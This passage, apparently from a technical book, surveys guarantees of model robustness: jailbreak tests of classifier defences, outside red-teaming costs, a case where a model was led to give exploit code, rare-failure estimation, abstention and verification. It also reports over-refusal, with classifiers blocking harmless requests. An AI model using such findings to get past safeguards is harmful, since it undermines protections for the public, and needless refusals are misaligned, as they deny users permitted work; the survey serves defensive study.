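| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

One failure is too few to rank the production version against the others, although it had the lowest observed failure rate. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, so finding only one would not be surprising. At the oldest version's rate they would produce 3.7, and if attempts were independent, there would still be about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the production version uses less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

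The number of successful strategies found also depends on who searches for them. No participant found a strategy that drew detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage version. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. About 1,700 hours of attempts to break the production version produced no such strategy.

Successful attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Two disguising strategies cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other. But the loss varied, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers can find strategies that reduce accuracy less.

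Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or one request in 2,000, on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the defence running in the background. The rate includes any requests that the defence was right to refuse, so wrong refusals make up at most 0.05 percent of this traffic. They may be much more common among scientists, since the probe alone flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the production version adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7 percent for the first system of this kind.

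Outside testers have found that some developers' models are much easier to jailbreak than others. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes testing four models with several hundred thousand prompts, generated automatically by combining known attack techniques. It looked for jailbreaks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject and estimated what finding one would cost. It broke Grok 4.5 across all the subjects for $58 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI warns that this result is "not a certificate of safety", because it tested only a selection of attacks and assumed an attacker with little skill.

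More skilled attackers have done better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. Of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other, so safeguards can become much harder to break without becoming unbreakable.

Fable 5 shows that fixing a known weakness can be disruptive and still incomplete. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide code to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls in June 2026, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide for almost three weeks. It returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic expects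 that whatever gets through will not be detailed enough to help an attacker, but the classifier still does not block every prompt that uses this one known technique.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A less capable model answers the blocked requests, so users still get a reply, but of lower quality. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks in early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November, than with Fable 5.1, and that it considers the safeguards equally robust. If so, many of the requests that Fable 5.1 blocked did not need to be blocked.

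## Weaker guarantees that can be met

Developers who cannot prove that a model is right on every input can seek a weaker guarantee. They can cover most inputs, let the model abstain on unfamiliar inputs, rule out only catastrophic outputs, or limit the guarantee to inputs or components that they can describe and check.

### Most inputs instead of all

The most common weaker guarantee is statistical: with 95 percent confidence, the model fails with probability at most p on an input drawn at random from a distribution D.

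If a model's failure rate is p, its chance of passing n random tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5 percent at pn = 3, so after n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. After a million such tests, the bound is about 3 in a million.

The calculation uses only the number of tests and failures, so it works for models of any size and inputs of any dimension. But a bound of 3 in a million still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and reducing that to 3 would take a billion tests without a failure. The bound also holds only while inputs come from D. An adversary needs just one failure and searches for it instead of drawing inputs from D.

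One reply is to choose a much wider D. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest a distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model could meet in use. If the failure rate under that distribution is lower than the probability of the least likely input, none of these inputs can cause a failure. But with 100,000 possible tokens, each 20-token prompt has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under a uniform distribution, so ruling out a single bad prompt means distinguishing a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ from zero.

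### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, tested ways to estimate such small probabilities on three language models, with one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, given strings of random tokens such as scraps of Python code. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers measured them by running each model about 4 billion times on each kind of input, but they allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

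Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare output is common, and then corrects for the change. Suppose one random input in 10 million produces a certain output. A search might find a distribution that draws each of those inputs a million times as often, so that one input in ten produces the output. Counting each hit as one millionth of a hit then gives 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷, the correct rate.

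This method's weakness is that the search has to find inputs that produce the output. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, for example, nobody can find an input that yields a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the function's output as random.

Activation extrapolation avoids the search. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 runs yield about 4 billion artificial activations, some of which may produce the rare output even if no recorded one did. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

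Both kinds of method beat plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate the probability.

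The paper's own method divides the path to a rare event into stages. If a tenth of the samples reach each stage from the one before, nine stages give a probability of one in a billion. The method works on activations, so it needs no text that triggers the event. Its estimates were less biased than those of extrapolation but more scattered. Which method was better depended on how errors were scored. When underestimates were penalised heavily, which is the relevant case for a catastrophic failure, the method that overestimated the probability did better.

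Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) present a method that uses no samples in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. It calculates an approximate distribution of the activations at each layer from the weights. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the typical error was under 30 percent for events with a probability of about two in a million, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With the same computation, sampling does worse than always guessing zero. A developer could also train a network to lower such an estimate, so that it learns to avoid an event that never occurred in training. So far the method works well only for networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs.

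Researchers have estimated how often trained language models fail in more realistic settings, but with weaker guarantees. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74.0 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. The team used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given request with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Harmless-looking rewordings changed that probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence of a low probability for similar ones.

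In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from tested prompts to a larger number of untested ones. They measure how likely each test prompt is to produce the unwanted behaviour, fit a line to the ten highest values on a suitable scale, and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that attackers don't adapt. Forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were too low 34 percent of the time, so the method can warn a developer but doesn't give an upper bound on the risk.

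### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A model that abstains near its decision boundary can still be confidently wrong about an input unlike anything in its training data. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee that covers any test inputs, however far they are from ordinary ones.

The learner first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples from a distribution P. Then n fresh inputs arrive from P, and an adversary who knows everything about h replaces as many of them as it likes with anything it likes. The learner sees the resulting test set, without labels, and decides which inputs to answer. Let v be the VC dimension of the class of rules the learner considers, and suppose the true rule belongs to that class. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, two shares are both at most

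ε* = √((2v/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

The guarantee bounds both the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly and the share of the n original inputs, before any replacement, that it would refuse. For v = 10, a million examples and δ = 1 percent, the bound is 2.0 percent.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Choose an h that fits every training example.
2. Look for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε* of the test set, counting only inputs not yet refused.
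3. If there is one, refuse every input on which the two disagree and repeat step 2. Otherwise, stop.

The true rule is a candidate in step 2, because it agrees with h on the training examples. If h still answered more than a share ε* of the test set wrongly, the search would find a candidate and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, the errors are within this bound. The algorithm also never refuses a training example, and the original test inputs come from the same distribution, so it is unlikely to refuse many of them.

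The learner needs to see the test inputs because an adversary who finds one mistake can repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten letters, making 3,000 nearly identical copies of misclassified ones. An abstaining network that ignored the test set got the copies wrong. A simple version of their method learned to tell training inputs from test inputs, which let it refuse most of the copies. They also give an example without an adversary, a lung-scan classifier trained before 2019. Each COVID-19 scan might look normal on its own, but a cluster of similar new scans would stand out.

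The guarantee sets no fixed limit on refusals of altered inputs. If the adversary replaces half the test set, the learner may refuse that half as well as a share ε* of the rest. The guarantee also requires more data than ordinary learning does. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error in ordinary learning shrinks in proportion to v/n, but here it shrinks in proportion to √(v/n), and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can do better for every class.

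The most serious objection is that the true rule for reading photographs or scans doesn't belong to any known class of small VC dimension. If even the best rule in the class errs on a share η of inputs, a learner can't guarantee that both errors and needless refusals stay below √(η/8), which is 3.5 percent for η = 1 percent. Step 2 also requires an exact search, although an approximate method with an ordinary neural network worked in the letter experiment. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) made the search practical for several simple classes, including linear classifiers, by giving the first efficient algorithms for them, but there is still no proof for large networks.

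*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) turns a learner that can only accept or reject a whole test set into one that can refuse single inputs. The new learner runs the original separately on different regions of the input space and refuses every input in the regions the original rejects.

Some methods decide for each input whether to accept it. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that rejects an input if the radius within which the model's answer can be proved constant is too small. On one MNIST network, it rejected 75 percent of misclassified digits, at least 95 percent of attacked ones and only 3 percent of correctly classified ones. But the attacks weren't designed to evade this defence, and an attacker can increase an image's radius by pushing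 it further past the decision boundary.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Many systems have to answer each input before they see the next. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) introduced a version of the problem for such systems. Ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, an adversary inserts others, and the learner isn't told which are which. Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. The learner sees the correct label after each input.

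If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, it can do very well. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner that makes at most

v · ln(1 + T) / ln(4/3)

mistakes on T inputs, with an average of at most two needless abstentions. For v = 1 and a million inputs, that is at most 48 mistakes, however many inputs the adversary inserts. "Knowing" the distribution here means being able to calculate exact probabilities under it, which an archive of past inputs only approximates.

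Without that knowledge, the learner does much worse. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that mistakes and needless abstentions together can reach the order of √T, or about 1,000 for a million inputs, even when v = 1. Their adversary divides the stream into about √T blocks, only one of which contains ordinary inputs, and the learner can't tell which. An abstention therefore has about a 1/√T chance of being needless. The adversary arranges the labels so that an answer has about the same chance of being wrong, and so that the labels in one block don't help the learner predict those in the next. Whether the learner answers or abstains, each input adds about 1/√T to the expected total of mistakes and needless abstentions, so the total over T inputs is about √T.

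The learner can trade mistakes against needless abstentions. Blanchard and colleagues show that, for any 0 ≤ α < 1, it can hold mistakes to the order of T^α if it accepts needless abstentions of the order of vT^(1−α), and that no learner can do better for every class. With v = 1, a million inputs and α = ¼, that means about 32 mistakes and 32,000 needless abstentions, ignoring constants. This result covers an adversary who fixes the inserted inputs in advance. For one who adapts to the learner's answers, they have similar bounds only for certain classes, such as linear classifiers.

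### Forbidding only catastrophic outputs

The requirement that no prompt lead to a forbidden output can apply to any model, not only language models. For every input x, the model must avoid a set B(x) of catastrophic outputs, but may otherwise give poor or wrong outputs.

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued for a weaker guarantee in his 2018 essay *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance*. He distinguished benign failures, in which a model performs badly in a situation it can't handle, from malign ones, in which it actively works against the people it should serve. He thought that eliminating every benign failure was neither necessary nor possible, and that work on worst-case performance should focus on the malign ones.

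Avoiding catastrophe on every input should be easier than being right on every input, which requires knowing the answer to every question, however obscure. To avoid catastrophe, a model only has to choose a safe output for each input, provided one exists. When in doubt, it can decline or do something harmless.

But something has to recognise the catastrophic outputs. If a second model does this, an adversary can attack that model instead, and the original problem seems to return. However, the second model can be very cautious, rejecting many harmless outputs as long as it never accepts a catastrophic one. If ordinary outputs are far from catastrophic, this caution has little effect on ordinary use.

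Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, mostly at the nonprofit Redwood Research, tested that reply in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). They had a language model continue short stories and counted any continuation in which someone gets hurt as a "catastrophe". A classifier rejected every continuation it rated even slightly likely to describe an injury. On ordinary story prompts, this reduced the share of continuations describing an injury from 2.4 percent to 0.003 percent without noticeably lowering the quality of the stories.

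Worst-case performance was much less impressive. The team hired people to find injuries that the classifier would miss, and trained it on what they found. After this training, the average time attackers needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool that suggested edits, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier's caution had made failures rare on ordinary inputs, but a person could still find one in under an hour. The researchers had hoped for a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell, and later acknowledged that they had fallen well short.

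More recently, Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related questions have applied the same idea at much larger scale. Getting past them takes far more effort, though people have done it. In latent adversarial training, which Wu and Hilton discuss, the attack changes the model's internal activations instead of its input, so training can use failures that nobody knows how to trigger with a prompt. Wu and Hilton propose training a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophic output. Using importance sampling for the estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because it relies on inputs that trigger the output. Activation extrapolation would give a new method that doesn't depend on finding such inputs. None of this work has produced a large model proven to have no catastrophic outputs.

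### Realistic inputs only

A developer can also keep the demand for correct answers but apply it only to realistic inputs. A generator G, which turns random numbers u into an image G(u), can supply the formal description that this requires. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, train a separate generator G_c for each class c and call a classifier f robust if, for every class,

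P[ f(G_c(u′)) = c for every u′ within ε of u ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The perturbation changes u, the random numbers fed to the generator, instead of the pixels. A small change to u might thicken a stroke or tilt a digit, which changes many pixels but usually leaves the digit readable. The requirement no longer covers meaningless noise, as long as the generator rarely produces it.

Even without perturbations, the generated images were a harder test than the standard one. Fijalkow and Gupta tested eight MNIST classifiers that all scored over 99 percent on the standard test digits. The classifiers scored between 92.8 and 97.7 percent on images from generators trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits. A few of these errors may be due to flawed images, since people could identify only 96 of 100 sample images from one generator.

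Checking the full condition requires a proof for each sampled u, and a precision of one percentage point requires about 10,000 samples. At a minute per proof, checking one small classifier would take about a week, so the team looked for counterexamples instead. Their attacks found realistic counterexamples in under a minute.

The guarantee depends on the generator, which may leave out the images that cause errors. Fijalkow and Gupta reply that two generators trained on separate sets of digits gave similar results. This shows the measurement is stable, but both sets came from the same collection, so both generators would omit whatever the collection omits. An attacker can also submit a file that no generator would produce.

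### Proofs about one component

The domain can also be narrow because the component is small. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, read only five numbers each. Whether a proof about one of them says anything about the whole aircraft depends on three conditions:

- Every input that reaches the component lies in the region the proof covers, or something checks this and switches to a safe fallback.
- The proven property, together with stated assumptions about the other parts, implies the property wanted of the system.
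- The component in use behaves like the one in the proof, including how it rounds numbers.

Suppose a large network proposes doses for an insulin pump, and a simple program between the two reduces any dose above a fixed limit to that limit. Every dose has to pass through the program, so a proof that its output never exceeds the limit holds for the whole device, whatever the network does, even under attack. But the limit doesn't prevent the device from giving too little insulin, which can also kill.

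Where a verified component sits in the system matters more than its size. If a camera network estimates the distance to another aircraft and a verified controller acts on that estimate, the proof covers the controller's response but not errors in the estimate, such as a reading of two kilometres when the distance is 200 metres.

The properties people can prove about small components are rarely the ones they care about most. A dose limit is easy to state, for example, but the right dose for a particular patient isn't. The best remedy is to design the system so that the actions that could do the worst harm have to pass through a simple component. That works for doses, speeds and payments, which are numbers with a natural limit. It works much less well for text, because no simple program can recognise a dangerous answer.

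### The four guarantees in a hospital

Suppose a model reads a million chest scans a year and either closes each case as healthy or refers it to a doctor. The worst failure is closing the case of a patient with a visible tumour.

| Relaxation | What the hospital could claim | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most inputs | After 300,000 test scans with no missed tumour, at most one scan in 100,000 leads to a miss, with 95 percent confidence | Up to 10 misses a year, and more after a change of scanner or patients |
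| Abstention on unfamiliar inputs | At most 2 percent wrong answers on any million scans, and at most 2 percent needless referrals | Up to 20,000 wrong answers, and a flood of referrals when many scans are unfamiliar |
| No catastrophic outputs | The model never closes a case with a visible tumour, though it may refer healthy patients | The model fails to recognise a tumour, and so doesn't refer it |
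| A verified component | A simple program refers every scan from an unapproved scanner and every patient who reports coughing blood | The model misses a tumour in a patient who meets neither condition |

The figures for abstention assume a million labelled scans, a true rule from a class with v = 10, and a learner that sees the whole year's scans before deciding which to answer. Even then, the bound on errors is 2,000 times as high as the statistical bound. But it would still hold during an epidemic of a new disease, when the statistical bound no longer applies.

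The ban on catastrophic outputs comes closest to what the hospital wants. A model that refers every patient satisfies the ban but saves the doctors no work. If the model closes some cases, the hospital would need evidence that it recognises every visible tumour. For large networks, the available evidence is statistical.

Of the guarantees in the table, only the verified program's is certain, and it covers only facts recorded outside the image. If someone alters scans to hide tumours, the statistical bound no longer holds, but the program still refers everyone who meets its conditions.

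The hospital could also have the program send a random 2 percent of closed cases to a doctor. If the model closed half of the million cases, doctors would check 10,000 of them a year. If they found no tumours, the bound on misses among closed cases would be 3 in 10,000. That is much weaker than the bound from the original test, but it would be based on the hospital's current scanners and patients.
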